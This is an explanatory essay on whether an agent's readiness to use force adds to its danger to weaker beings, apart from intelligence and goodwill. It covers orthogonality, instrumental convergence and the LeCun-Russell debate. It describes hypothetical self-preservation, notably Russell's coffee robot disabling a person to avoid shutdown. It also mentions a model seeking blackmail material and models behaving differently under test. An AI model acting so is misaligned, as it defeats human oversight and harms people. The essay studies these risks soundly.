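# Intelligence, aggression and the danger a stronger agent poses to weaker beings

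## The claim and the terms it uses

People who debate whether advanced AI would be safe for humans often reason from how stronger creatures already treat weaker ones, especially how humans treat animals. A recurring claim is that an agent's readiness to use violence affects how much danger it poses to weaker beings, separately from how intelligent it is and how friendly it feels towards them. An agent here is anything that acts to achieve goals, such as a person, a chimpanzee or an AI system. The claim has no single author, and "separately" can mean several things.

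Suppose two equally intelligent people each look after a dog. The dogs are much alike, and the keepers care about them equally. One keeper is quick to use force and slaps the dog without thinking when it steals food or growls. The other will shout, wait or walk away first. Suppose also that each dog misbehaves a hundred times a year, that the first keeper hits the dog on ten of those occasions and the second on one, and that one blow in fifty does lasting injury. The first keeper's dog can then expect 0.2 lasting injuries a year from blows, and the second keeper's dog 0.02. This tenfold difference comes entirely from how readily the keepers use force.

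The numbers are invented, and the example assumes that the two keepers can care equally, which is the point that most needs defending. One might object that somebody who hits a dog ten times a year plainly cares about it less. Whether that is right depends on what "care" means. If care is just a summary of how a person treats the dog, keepers who differ in violence must also differ in care, and there is nothing left to investigate. If care is the weight a person gives to the dog's welfare when deciding what to do, two keepers can care equally and still differ in violence, because a person may hit the dog in temper without deciding to. The second definition is more useful because it leaves the question open to evidence.

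AI regulators already work as if temperament might matter. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary set of rules that developers can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025) has one list for what a model can do, such as offensive hacking and long-horizon planning, and another for its "propensities", or tendencies, such as lawlessness, power-seeking and using its capabilities in harmful ways. A further list covers outside factors such as access to tools and computing power. Aggression does not appear by name, though the chapter describes the lists as non-exhaustive.

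One rule in the chapter involves a question much like the one about the dogs. To treat a new model as no more dangerous than an older one, a developer must show, among other things, that the new model scores no higher on capability tests. The developer must also know of no difference in propensities that could foreseeably raise the risk by a material amount. This second requirement would be unnecessary if propensities made no difference to the risk from equally capable models.

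There is still little evidence behind such rules. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes propensity research as the study of how often and why AI systems use capabilities that undermine human control. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), nobody can yet reliably determine whether or how the capabilities and propensities of today's models would scale up into a loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) criticizes many evaluations for reporting performance figures without linking them to the risk of losing control.

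### Definitions

**Intelligence** is the ability to find effective means to ends across many kinds of problem. This is close to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general" in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). For AI models, the usual term is capability. The definition doesn't require the ends to be good, so more intelligence can raise or lower the danger to a weaker being. If two dog owners have the same temper and are equally fond of the dog, the more intelligent one is more likely to notice that it can reach the chocolate. But if someone wants to get rid of the dog, the same extra intelligence leaves the dog worse off.

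People do not readily separate intelligence from goodness. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* reports nine pre-registered studies, with a total of 3,895 participants, on whether people infer a machine's morality from its intelligence. The researchers regard this inference as an apparent misconception and contrast their results with earlier work that treated intelligence and morality as independent parts of how people judge others.

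**Power** is the ability to impose an outcome on others. It depends partly on intelligence, but also on tools, numbers and organisation. A rifle gives a farmer more power over a fox without making the farmer more intelligent. A toddler in a tantrum may be as ready to hit as any violent adult, but has little power over a dog that can leave the room.

A **weaker being** is one that cannot effectively resist or retaliate against the agent. Among equals, fear of retaliation restrains even people with bad tempers. A small dog's keeper has very little retaliation to fear, so the dog's safety depends more on the keeper's character and on third parties such as neighbours and the law.

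**Friendly attitude** is the weight an agent gives to another being's welfare when it decides what to do. For example, two dog owners might be equally intelligent and never hit an animal, but one loves her dog while the other is indifferent to his and forgets to fill its water bowl in August. The indifferent owner's dog is in more danger, even though he is no more aggressive than the other owner.

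**Aggression** is behaviour that harms or threatens another being in order to overcome it, and violence is its physical form. Psychologists and biologists separate reactive aggression, which a threat or frustration sets off, from proactive aggression, which an agent plans for gain. The quick keeper's slap is reactive. A man who beats a dog to make it fight for money is proactively aggressive, and may be calm while he does it. An essay in Quillette (2017) uses the panda as an example of aggression varying while intelligence does not. Pandas descend from the same predator ancestor as other bears and, according to the essay, are less ferocious but no dumber. The comparison is loose, since pandas live on bamboo and have little reason to attack anything.

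A **disposition** is a stable tendency to act in a certain way in given circumstances. The standard philosophical example is a fragile glass. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) explains that an object can have a disposition without ever showing it, so a glass that nobody ever strikes is still fragile. Aggressiveness works the same way. A short-tempered keeper may go for years without hitting an unusually obedient dog and still be aggressive.

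A plain "would if" is too simple to define a disposition, as in defining an irascible man as one who would become angry if someone provoked him. *Finkish Dispositions* (Lewis, 1997) gives this example and rejects the definition. The problem is that testing a thing can change it. The philosopher C. B. Martin imagined a dead electrical wire attached to a device that makes the wire live whenever a conductor is about to touch it. The wire would conduct electricity if touched, but it is dead until then.

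A glass wrapped in enough packing material will survive a blow, although on the usual view it is as fragile as before. Philosophers call the packing a masker because it prevents the glass from breaking without changing its disposition to break. A keeper whose wife always steps in before the slap lands has a masked disposition, and an AI model that behaves well only under test may also have one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some models can tell testing from real use. A clean record is therefore weak evidence of a gentle disposition unless one knows what circumstances the agent has met and who was watching.

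**Danger** is the expected harm an agent causes, whether or not it intends any. Expected harm is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, added up over all the possible harms. Article 3 of the EU's AI Act similarly defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. An agent can therefore be dangerous without being aggressive, just as a driver who likes hedgehogs can still run them over.

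### Final goals and dispositions

Much of the theoretical writing on intelligence and danger in AI starts from two theses that Bostrom set out in 2012. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. A superintelligent machine's only final goal might be to make paperclips or count grains of sand. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means, because resources, survival and better technology help with nearly any goal.

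Both theses start from an agent's ultimate goals, while the claim about violence concerns how the agent behaves in pursuing them. Two farmers may both want only a profitable farm and differ a great deal in how soon they resort to force, and two people who want opposite things may have the same temper. Accepting the orthogonality thesis therefore doesn't commit anyone to a view about aggression. That would take a parallel thesis that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any readiness to use force.

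A complication limits where the claim about violence can apply. An agent that reasons perfectly and acts only on its reasoning uses force only when force serves its goals best, so its goals, powers and situation fully determine its "aggressiveness". Aggression can make a difference of its own only if the agent falls short of this ideal, by acting on impulse or habit, or if it cares about violence as such, for example by enjoying domination or by recoiling from violence even when violence would serve its other goals. In the second case, its attitude to violence is among its final goals, so the orthogonality thesis covers it.

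People and other animals easily meet the condition because they have tempers, and many like or loathe fighting for its own sake. How far AI models resemble them in this is an empirical question that the definitions don't settle.

### Three meanings of "independent"

Someone who calls intelligence and violence independent might be making any of three claims, which are worth naming because arguments slide between them.

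- **Possibility:** any combination of the two could exist. There could be brilliant brutes and brilliant pacifists, and dull ones of both kinds.
- **No correlation:** among the agents that actually exist, the more intelligent are neither more nor less violent on average than the rest.
- **Separate contribution:** if we hold an agent's intelligence, friendly attitude and power fixed and make it more violent, the danger to weaker beings goes up.

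The claim about violence and danger is the last of these, and it does not depend on the other two. Any combination of height and weight is possible within wide limits, yet taller people tend to be heavier, so two traits can be correlated even when they can combine freely. Correlated factors can also contribute separately to an outcome. Smokers tend to drink more than other people, but smoking and drinking each raise the risk of throat cancer. Likewise, if intelligent people turned out to be gentler on average, violence could still matter just as much among people of equal intelligence.

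Aggression probably adds more danger the more powerful the agent is, so "separate" contributions to danger do not simply add up. Violence adds almost nothing to the danger from a toddler but a great deal to the danger from a grown man with a stick. This is one reason people raise the question about AI systems that might become very powerful.

In the debate about goals, some people have already moved from claiming that intelligence can accompany almost any motives to claiming that the two are uncorrelated. In the Effective Altruism Forum essay *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, Sasha Cooper (2022) accuses advocates of work on AI risk of a "motte and bailey" argument, in which a speaker makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. The modest claim is that almost any set of motives could in theory accompany high intelligence, so AI will not necessarily be friendly. The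 boldest is that there is almost no relationship between intelligence and motives, which makes a friendly AI extremely unlikely. Cooper places a third claim between these two, that there is a substantial chance of unfriendly AI and good reason for caution, and considers it plausible but in need of its own evidence.

The word "orthogonal" causes some of the confusion, because many people who know some statistics take it to mean uncorrelated. *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong's defence of a narrower version of Bostrom's thesis, summarises the original as the idea that final goals and intelligence levels "are independent of each other", which could refer either to correlation or to which combinations are possible. Bostrom is more careful in a footnote, where he says the thesis is about which combinations are logically possible, and that giving a superintelligent agent some chosen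 goal might still be hard in practice. Arbital's reference article *Orthogonality Thesis* also treats it as a claim about possible designs, which leaves open what human researchers would want to build.

Cooper also tried to find out how common the confusion is. In one online poll, 14 of 16 respondents took the thesis to imply no relationship, or only an extremely weak one, between intelligence and goals. In a second poll with different wording, 10 of 13 chose options about theoretical possibility, although an early comment may have steered them. Both samples are tiny, and Cooper estimates that between 20 and 80 per cent of informed effective altruists hold the stronger reading, a range too wide to be of much use. Whatever the polls show, an argument that a clever agent could have terrible goals gives almost no information about how often clever agents will have them.

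It is easy to make the same mistake about violence, in either direction. Someone who accepts that a violent superintelligence is possible may end up treating intelligence as no guide to violence at all. Another person may notice that the cleverest people they know are gentle and conclude that a clever machine would have to be gentle too.

The claims need different kinds of evidence. A combination can be shown to be possible by a theoretical argument that nothing in the nature of intelligence rules it out, or by one clear example. Showing a correlation requires measuring many agents, and the result holds only for the kind of agent measured. A correlation found among humans may come from their shared evolution or their schooling, and an AI model's history is not much like either.

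Showing that aggression contributes separately to the danger requires comparing agents that match in intelligence, friendly attitude and power but differ in aggression. Researchers who study people cannot create such matches, so they have to adjust for the other differences statistically, which works only for the differences they measured. Animal breeders can get closer by selecting for tameness over many generations and then checking what else has changed. AI developers can get closer still by training two copies of one model to differ in a single tendency, though the training may shift other tendencies too.

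## Theoretical arguments that intelligence and violence can vary separately

Defenders of the orthogonality thesis have made the most developed case for separating intelligence from motivation of any kind. The thesis concerns final goals rather than temper, but much of the case also applies to an agent's readiness to use force. It applies least well to impulsive violence, because an agent that keeps acting against its own plans is in one sense less intelligent for doing so.

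### Bostrom's and Armstrong's arguments

Bostrom begins by warning against picturing every possible mind as roughly human. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem to have had vastly different personalities, but their brains were nearly identical, and their minds were very similar compared with the full range of possible minds. An artificial mind could be far less like a human one, and need not care at all about food, injury or reputation.

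His central argument is that if intelligence is skill at finding means to ends, a search for the best plan can serve any end, much as the drivers of an ambulance and a getaway car can use the same map.

One objection to the thesis is that a very intelligent agent would discover moral truths, and that knowing them would change what it wanted. The philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire, which would block the objection. Bostrom gives three ways the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. The agent might have standing desires strong enough to override its moral beliefs. A highly intelligent agent might never form those beliefs. Or a system might find excellent plans while being so alien that it has nothing resembling beliefs and desires.

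Bostrom also separates intelligence from rationality in any richer sense. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it falls on a Tuesday, and who would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. The man may well be irrational, but he could still be a superb planner. Bostrom concedes minor limits on how intelligence and goals can combine. A very simple system may lack the memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent agent with a strong desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

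Armstrong defends the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal is not hopelessly complex and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence. He argues for this in three steps, starting with ideal agents and ending with ones that people might build.

AIXI is an idealised, mathematically defined agent that maximises whatever reward signal it receives. Changing the reward changes what AIXI pursues but not how well it pursues it. No computer could run AIXI, so Armstrong imagines an AIXI-like being designing a realistic AI to serve its goal. Anyone who thinks that no efficient AI could have that goal must also think that this designer would fail, and that a strongly motivated human society with a million years to try would fail too.

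Armstrong next considers human-level AI. Humans have included saints, serial killers, people of great empathy and the crowds who used to enjoy public executions. He argues that if any person has ever had a particular goal, people who could build human-level AI could build one with that goal. They could also give an AI goals that no human has had. For example, he describes an AI in which a simple routine threatens to erase the rest of the system unless it serves some arbitrary goal. A gunman can similarly redirect a hostage's efforts without making the hostage less intelligent.

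For superhuman AI, Armstrong argues mainly against the idea that all superintelligences designed by humans would end up with one of a small set of goals. If that were true, designers who wanted to give an AI some other goal would fail even if they foresaw its goals changing and tried to prevent it. He also describes a hypothetical "oracle", a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. Someone could connect it to a human-level agent with almost any goal, and together they would be a superintelligence with that goal. Anyone who denies that such a pair could exist must also deny that an oracle could be built, which is an odd position because every superintelligence must be able to predict consequences.

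These arguments put the burden of proof on people who expect intelligence to bring good goals. They are weaker as evidence that the thesis is true. Armstrong acknowledges that they make it more likely for AI that people could build, but do not prove it.

### From final goals to a readiness to use force

Both men's arguments apply directly to an agent that enjoys or hates violence for its own sake, since that attitude is a final goal.

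The part of Armstrong's argument about human motives applies best to violence. His paper opens with scientists, who are all highly intelligent but vary enormously in character. They include the humanitarian Darwin, the vindictive Newton, the mathematician turned bomber Ted Kaczynski, and Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's wartime biological experiments on prisoners. These few examples show only that such combinations of intelligence and character are possible. A digital copy of a hot-tempered genius's brain would presumably have the same temper as well as the same goals.

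These arguments apply less easily to impulsive violence. AIXI is an ideal agent, so it never lashes out against its own interests. For less perfect agents, much depends on how intelligence is defined. Armstrong counts an agent as intelligent if it is effective at achieving its goals, so every outburst that sets back those goals makes it less intelligent by definition. Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction and planning, which a brilliant planner still has even if it sometimes acts before planning.

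Even on Armstrong's definition, intelligence limits violence least when the victim is weaker than the attacker. A man who hits his boss loses his job, but he can usually kick a stray dog without losing anything he wants. A temper he takes out only on stray dogs hardly makes him less effective, so it hardly counts against his intelligence.

A temper may also be less stable than a goal. An agent that wants paperclips has a reason to keep wanting them, because fewer would exist if it stopped. Bostrom calls this "goal-content integrity". A bad temper gives an agent no similar reason to keep it. A man who wants to save his marriage may also want to be rid of his temper, and an AI that could rewrite itself might delete any tendency that interfered with its plans. Such an AI would probably keep only the violence that served its goals.

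An intelligent agent might make itself gentle on purpose. Bostrom notes that agents who can inspect one another's goals have a reason to adopt goals that make them trustworthy partners. But this gives an agent a reason to be gentle only with those whose trust is useful to it, and weaker beings might not benefit because they have little to offer or withhold.

Today's AI models are not ideal reasoners and are not free to rewrite themselves. Researchers measure their tendencies separately from their capabilities. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a model that knows how to teach someone to make a bioweapon but refrains. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports tests of four tendencies: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, introversion, and "ultracrepidarianism", the habit of giving opinions on subjects one knows nothing about.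 Among models with similar capabilities, differences in these tendencies predicted how well they performed on tasks.

This is direct evidence that tendencies can vary while capability stays about the same, although none of the four is aggression. It also means that a model's score on a task may reflect its tendencies as well as its ability. A follow-up, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), covers more traits, drawn from existing psychological work on AI. Its method shifts a model along a scale from −3 to +3 by changing its instructions, then estimates the model's new position from its answers. If changing the instructions can move a model along such a scale, the tendency can hardly be a fixed consequence of the model's intelligence.

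### Intelligence that reflects on its own goals

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept that one kind of intelligence can go with any goal, but doubt that this is the kind to worry about. The standard argument for catastrophic risk has two premises: that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goals (the orthogonality thesis). They think "intelligence" means different things in the two premises. An AI beyond human control would need general intelligence, like a person's but greater. The orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which finds ways to reach a goal but never questions the goal.

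Müller and Cannon use chess as an illustration. An adult playing a small child may realise that beating the child isn't the point, and let the child win. An ordinary chess program can't do this because it has no information about anything beyond the board, and the same limitation keeps it from threatening anyone. To become dangerous, it would have to take account of things outside the game, such as the fact that it can't win if somebody turns it off. (The better-known example of this reasoning is a robot sent to fetch coffee.) Müller and Cannon ask why an AI capable of that wouldn't also consider whether winning was worth it.

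They list thoughts that a vastly improved Go-playing program could supposedly have, such as that killing all humans would improve its chances of winning. They then list thoughts it apparently could not have, such as that stabbing a person hurts them and should therefore be avoided, or that some things matter more than Go. They say the division between the two lists seems arbitrary.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that a superintelligent program could certainly have all these thoughts, but questions whether it would conclude that they were true. More intelligence makes an agent less likely to believe falsehoods, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" just means "wins more games" to the Go player, then keeping a promise is no better to it than breaking one when the number of wins is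 the same, and a superintelligent player would see this clearly.

Häggström, a mathematician, also thinks that an agent which did reflect on its goals would rarely change them, because it could only judge a new goal by the one it already holds. A paperclip maximiser considering a switch to preserving ecosystems would ask which choice leads to more paperclips, and would nearly always keep its goal. It would switch only in odd cases, such as when a stronger AI threatened to destroy every paperclip it found but offered to make 10¹⁷ paperclips if the maximiser switched.

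Häggström acknowledges that his argument could fail if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and discovering them compels the agent to act on them. The paperclip maximiser would then abandon its goal. He admits that his reply is slightly circular, because it assumes that stable goals like paperclip-making are possible. He doubts that all three suppositions hold, but can't rule it out. He also mentions a middle possibility, in which the goals of reflective agents drift towards one of several end points. Intelligence would then give some indication of an agent's goals without determining them.

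*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) agrees with Häggström that intelligence works within a goal and that wisdom is needed to ask whether the goal is worth pursuing. But it argues this partly on the grounds that orthogonality would be false if intelligence implied wisdom. That won't persuade Müller and Cannon, who deny that orthogonality holds for general intelligence.

Häggström's reply works well against the idea that reflection must improve an agent's goals, but it is less convincing for agents whose goals are vague and conflicting, as people's are. He attributes human flexibility about goals to confusion. He may be right, but a confused agent has more than one standard to judge by, so it has more room to change its mind.

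Reflection may also affect an agent's temper differently from its goals. A woman who loves her dog and sometimes slaps it can see that the slapping is a fault by the standard she already has, without discovering a moral truth. A farmer who cares nothing for rats could reflect at length and find no fault in his violence towards them except where it wastes his time. If agents judge themselves by their current goals, intelligence should make them gentler towards beings they already care about, but only make their violence towards others more efficient.

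However, an agent can see a fault in itself without correcting it. Weakness of will, in which an agent knows the right action but lacks the motivation to take it, is common in people. Müller and Cannon think it would take a lot of argument to show that a superintelligence could suffer from it. Häggström sets aside the idea that an AI might revise its goals and then not act on them, because the theory of AI defines a goal as whatever the system acts towards. That may be reasonable for the AI he has in mind, but applied to the woman with the dog, it would make slapping one of her goals and rule out the possibility that her temper made her act against her goals.

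### Values that come with intelligence

A more recent objection is that no real intelligence could work without values. Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that any real agent faces so many possibilities that it must ignore nearly all of them, and that its values determine what it pays attention to. With about 30 possible moves per turn and 60 turns, a game of chess allows roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences of moves, and the possibilities outside chess are unlimited. An animal spits out a bitter berry before the poison can kill it, so the taste stands in for natural selection. Heylighen concludes that evolved "intelligence is inherently value-laden" because knowledge and values evolved together in this way.

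He thinks that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, avoid the same problem by predicting plausible continuations of human writing, and that they absorb human values along with human knowledge. If asked to design the most efficient paperclip factory, a model would never suggest human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible continuation.

Even if all of this is right, Heylighen's argument connects intelligence only with having some values, and those values need not be gentle. The values that evolution produced often lead to violence. A wolf's values, for example, make it look for the weakest elk in the herd. Heylighen himself writes that natural selection promotes selfishness, and he traces pecking orders, wars and coups to competition for resources.

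Heylighen writes that a human-like ability to reason does not in the least imply a human-like desire for power. Animals had to compete, he argues, whereas people select AI systems for being useful, which tends to make the systems submissive and even sycophantic. Although he rejects orthogonality for language models, he therefore expects them to combine high intelligence with very little aggression.

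The argument about the number of possibilities is less persuasive. It rules out an agent that examines every option, but chess programs beat every human player without doing that, and their only goal is to win. Heylighen would fairly reply that their shortcuts work only for chess, but a general-purpose agent needs shortcuts that help it reach its goals, and those goals might be terrible.

His confidence about language models also seems too strong. He says that they will give ethical answers by default, since most published writing is morally acceptable. Yet he grants that a model helping a user who is about to lose a job might look for material to blackmail the user's boss, and he recommends extra training to prevent this. The learned values probably make decent behaviour more likely in familiar situations. But this means only that intelligence and decent behaviour usually go together in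 one kind of system, and other combinations remain possible.

### Whether equal friendliness leaves anything for temper to explain

A different objection accepts that goals can vary freely and denies that temper is anything extra. Suppose an agent uses force whenever its own gain, G, is greater than the harm to the victim, H, multiplied by the weight *w* that it gives to the victim's welfare:

G > *w*H

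Two agents with the same options, information and *w* will then do the same thing. If they were equally intelligent, powerful and friendly, they would be equally violent, whatever their tempers.

This is correct for agents that always follow the rule and care only about their own gain and the victim's welfare. It fails for impulsive people, such as the keeper who slaps a dog without thinking. The objector could answer that only the weight the keeper gave to the dog's welfare at that moment counts, and that it must have been low. But friendliness would then rise and fall from minute to minute, and one would still need a word, such as "temper", for the trait that makes it drop sharply more often in some people than in others.

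An agent can also have a low threshold for force without being impulsive. Two vets who are equally skilled and equally fond of animals might each have to treat a struggling cat. One tries a towel, then waits five minutes, and pins the cat down only if both fail. The other pins it down straight away. Both act deliberately, but the second vet will injure more cats over a career. Perhaps she values her time more, but that would be a difference in their other goals, not in intelligence or in how much they care about cats.

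Moral limits on means are the clearest case. Some people will not use force on an animal even when force would help it. An owner may be unable to bring herself to hold her dog down while someone pulls a thorn out of its paw. Concern for the dog would favour holding it down, so her reluctance must include an aversion to force itself. A gentler disposition does not always mean less harm, since hers leaves the dog worse off.

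One can describe such limits as goals. In an earlier draft of his paper, Armstrong points out that many rule-based moralities are equivalent to maximising a score that is 1 if the agent always makes the correct decision and 0 otherwise. An absolute ban on hitting would fit this form, so the orthogonality thesis would cover it. But never hitting anyone is a different goal from making others better off, so two equally friendly agents can differ in whether they follow such a ban.

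### A model with invented numbers

The following model is only an illustration. In each conflict, an agent stands to gain something by using force, and the gain is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. The agent uses force if the gain exceeds the sum of three restraints:

- concern for the victim, which is 30 for every agent
- aversion to force, which is 40 for a gentle agent and 5 for a violent one
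- fear of retaliation, which is 20 if the victim can hit back and 0 if it can't

A gentle agent that fears retaliation needs a gain of more than 90, which occurs 10 per cent of the time. The other probabilities are calculated in the same way.

| | Gentle agent uses force | Violent agent uses force | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim can retaliate | 10% | 45% | 35 points | 4.5 |
| Victim cannot retaliate | 30% | 65% | 35 points | about 2.2 |

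Temper and retaliation look independent if the effect of temper is measured as a difference, but not if it is measured as a ratio. The violent agent's chance of attacking is 35 percentage points higher than the gentle agent's, whether or not the victim can hit back. But the violent agent is 4.5 times as likely as the gentle one to attack a victim that can hit back, and only about 2.2 times as likely to attack one that can't, so by ratio temper matters less when the victim is defenceless.

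The gap is constant because the gains are spread evenly. Suppose instead that small gains are much more common than large ones, so that the chance of a gain exceeding a given size falls exponentially with that size, and that the average gain is 30. The chances of force become about 5 and 16 per cent when the victim can retaliate, and about 10 and 31 per cent when it can't. The ratio stays at 3.2, but the gap nearly doubles. A finding that temper matters more, or less, when victims are weak may therefore depend on whether the researcher measures its effect as a ratio or a gap.

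When the gains are evenly spread, losing the fear of retaliation triples the gentle agent's use of force but raises the violent agent's by less than half. An agent's good behaviour among equals can therefore be a poor guide to how it will treat the defenceless, especially if fear accounted for much of that behaviour.

In the model, intelligence affects the gain, which is best understood as the advantage of force over the next best option. A more intelligent agent may find more ways to profit from force, which raises the gain, but it may also find more peaceful ways to get what it wants, which lowers it. The model gives no reason to expect either effect to be larger.

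The number of times an agent does harm is the number of conflicts it has, multiplied by the rate at which it uses force and the rate at which that force succeeds. Suppose a violent but weak agent has 20 conflicts a year with victims who can retaliate, uses force in 45% of them, and succeeds in 10% of those attempts. It does harm 20 × 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.9 times a year. If a gentle but powerful agent has 200 conflicts a year with victims who can't retaliate, uses force in 30% of them, and succeeds in 90% of those attempts, it does harm 200 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 54 times a year, which is 60 times as often as the violent agent.

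Temper still matters in this example. If the powerful agent were violent, it would do harm 117 times a year instead of 54. If the weak agent were gentle, it would do harm 0.2 times a year instead of 0.9. The same difference in temper means 63 more harms a year from the powerful agent and less than one more from the weak agent.

### "Not automatically nice" and "dangerously un-nice"

None of these arguments shows how likely a powerful agent is to be violent or unfriendly. The economist Bryan Caplan (2016) made this point in reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about AI, who had asked him which of four statements he denied. The first was the orthogonality thesis, including the remark that AIs are not automatically nice. The second was instrumental convergence, and the third was that AI might gain capability very fast or end up far more capable than people. The fourth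 was that the first three together make unfriendly AI a critical problem.

Caplan accepted instrumental convergence and the premise that AIs are not automatically nice. He rejected the prediction about capability, a position that progress since then has made harder to hold. He also denied that Yudkowsky's conclusion followed. He wrote that no creature or group is automatically nice, certainly not humanity, so the premise was a flimsy reason to worry. In his view, Yudkowsky needed the stronger premise that AIs have "a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice". Caplan found even that plausible, but only because governments would build un-nice AIs on purpose, and he thought this no scarier than the un-nice governments that already exist.

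Yudkowsky replied in the comments by asking which of three things Caplan believed: that a paperclip maximiser was not un-nice enough to be dangerous, even if it was smarter than people; that it was harmless at around human intelligence and unlikely to get much smarter; or that AIs that un-nice were improbable unless governments made them deliberately.

Caplan is right about the logic, but "un-nice" can mean either hostile or merely harmful. Yudkowsky's example, a paperclip maximiser, is harmful without being hostile. Another reader pointed out at the time that Caplan had already accepted instrumental convergence, which seems to imply that people could make dangerous AIs by accident, even without malevolent governments.

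The two men later made a bet, and Caplan (2017) published the terms. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan would still win if an AI did enormous harm without ending the world, so the result may be weak evidence of how un-nice AIs tend to be.

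## Theoretical arguments that an agent can be dangerous without being aggressive

In September 2019 several leading AI researchers publicly debated whether a real AI system could do harm without hostility, as the imaginary paperclip maximiser would. The debate began with *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a short *Scientific American* article by the neuroscientist Tony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist.

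### Zador and LeCun's argument from evolution

Zador and LeCun think people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in human history. Our ancestors were often violent primates, and intelligence helped them gain rank and reproduce. But they see intelligence as a tool for survival that "does not generate the drive for domination, any more than horns do". Natural selection gave even very simple animals an instinct to survive. AI systems didn't evolve this way, so they had no need to develop such an instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

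The article's evidence comes from elephants and orangutans. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest mate. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance, although males sometimes fight over them. Zador and LeCun infer that dominance-seeking is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence, and add that the people who seek power are rarely the most intelligent.

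The comparison between the sexes is the best part of this argument. Male and female elephants are presumably about equally intelligent, so intelligence can't explain why the males fight more. But these examples all concern rivalry within a species, and an elephant may still flatten farmers' maize without any interest in ruling over them.

The step from animals to AI is weaker, because even if evolution produced the survival instinct in animals, something else could produce similar behaviour in machines. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, replied that ordinary planning would produce it.

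### The coffee-fetching robot

Russell replied to LeCun on Facebook, in an exchange preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He described a robot in a Markov decision process, a simple mathematical model in which an agent moves between states and collects rewards. The robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person might switch it off first, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. However small the chance that the person will switch it off, the robot's best plan for getting the coffee includes pressing the button. Russell stressed that the robot has no hatred, no desire for power and no built-in survival instinct.

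He gave no figures, but suppose the coffee is worth 1 to the robot and there is a 1% chance that the person switches it off. If the robot leaves the person alone, its expected value is 0.99. If it disables the person, its expected value is 1. A robot whose only goal is coffee will therefore disable the person to gain 0.01. If the robot also assigns a penalty of more than 0.01 to harming people, it will leave the person alone.

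A drive to dominate would be a bonus for attacking, and Zador and LeCun may well be right that AI would lack such a drive. But in the example, a robot without that bonus attacks even if it is merely indifferent to harming people. Disposition still matters, because a robot with an aversion to harming people worth 0.02 would spare the person, even if it were just as intelligent and wanted the coffee just as much.

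LeCun pointed out that the robot has no reason to preserve itself once it has delivered the coffee. That is true if it has only one coffee to deliver. But suppose it has to fetch a coffee every morning for a year, with a 1% chance each morning that the person switches it off for good before the coffee arrives. It can then expect to deliver only about 96 of the 365 coffees. Disabling the person on the first day would gain it about 269 coffees, so its aversion to doing so would have to exceed 269, instead of 0.01, to stop it.

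This limits how much a mild temper can protect anyone. A robot whose aversion to harming people is 0.005 would attack to secure a single coffee, while one whose aversion is 0.05 would not, but both would attack to secure a year's worth. A fixed difference in temper changes what the robot does when force is slightly useful, but not when force is very useful. Designers could avoid this by giving the robot an absolute ban on harming people, or by capping how much it values coffee.

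Russell's robot commits proactive aggression when it disables somebody to get them out of the way, because it plans the act for gain. The example therefore shows that an agent can act aggressively without anger, hatred or any love of power. An example of harm without aggression would be a robot that runs somebody over because its goals give it no reason to look where it is going.

After LeCun said that existential threats to humanity "have to be explicitly designed as such", Russell offered climate change as a real case of danger without aggression. Nobody created fossil-fuel companies to endanger humanity, but in Russell's view they pursued a fixed objective, profit, and outwitted the rest of the human race in doing so.

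### Safeguards and retaliation

LeCun mainly answered that nobody would build Russell's robot, because its designers would have to be clever enough to make a superintelligent machine and stupid enough to give it an objective without safeguards. He compared this to building a car without brakes. Francesca Rossi, another AI researcher, likewise asked why anyone who built a coffee robot that could kill people wouldn't also teach it that coffee isn't worth a life.

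Russell replied that people give machines the wrong objectives all the time. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and Russell took this as proof of his point. He said Facebook's platform was not very smart but was very powerful, because it reached billions of people for hours every day, and that its designers had still given it the wrong objective. LeCun thought the story unremarkable because, in his view, societies always correct their objectives when bad effects appear. He also thought changing a machine's objective should be easier than changing a person's.

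A wrong objective is much more dangerous when nobody can correct it. Facebook's engineers could change their ranking software's objective because the software made no plans to stop them. Russell's robot does make such plans, so its designers might have to get the objective right before switching it on.

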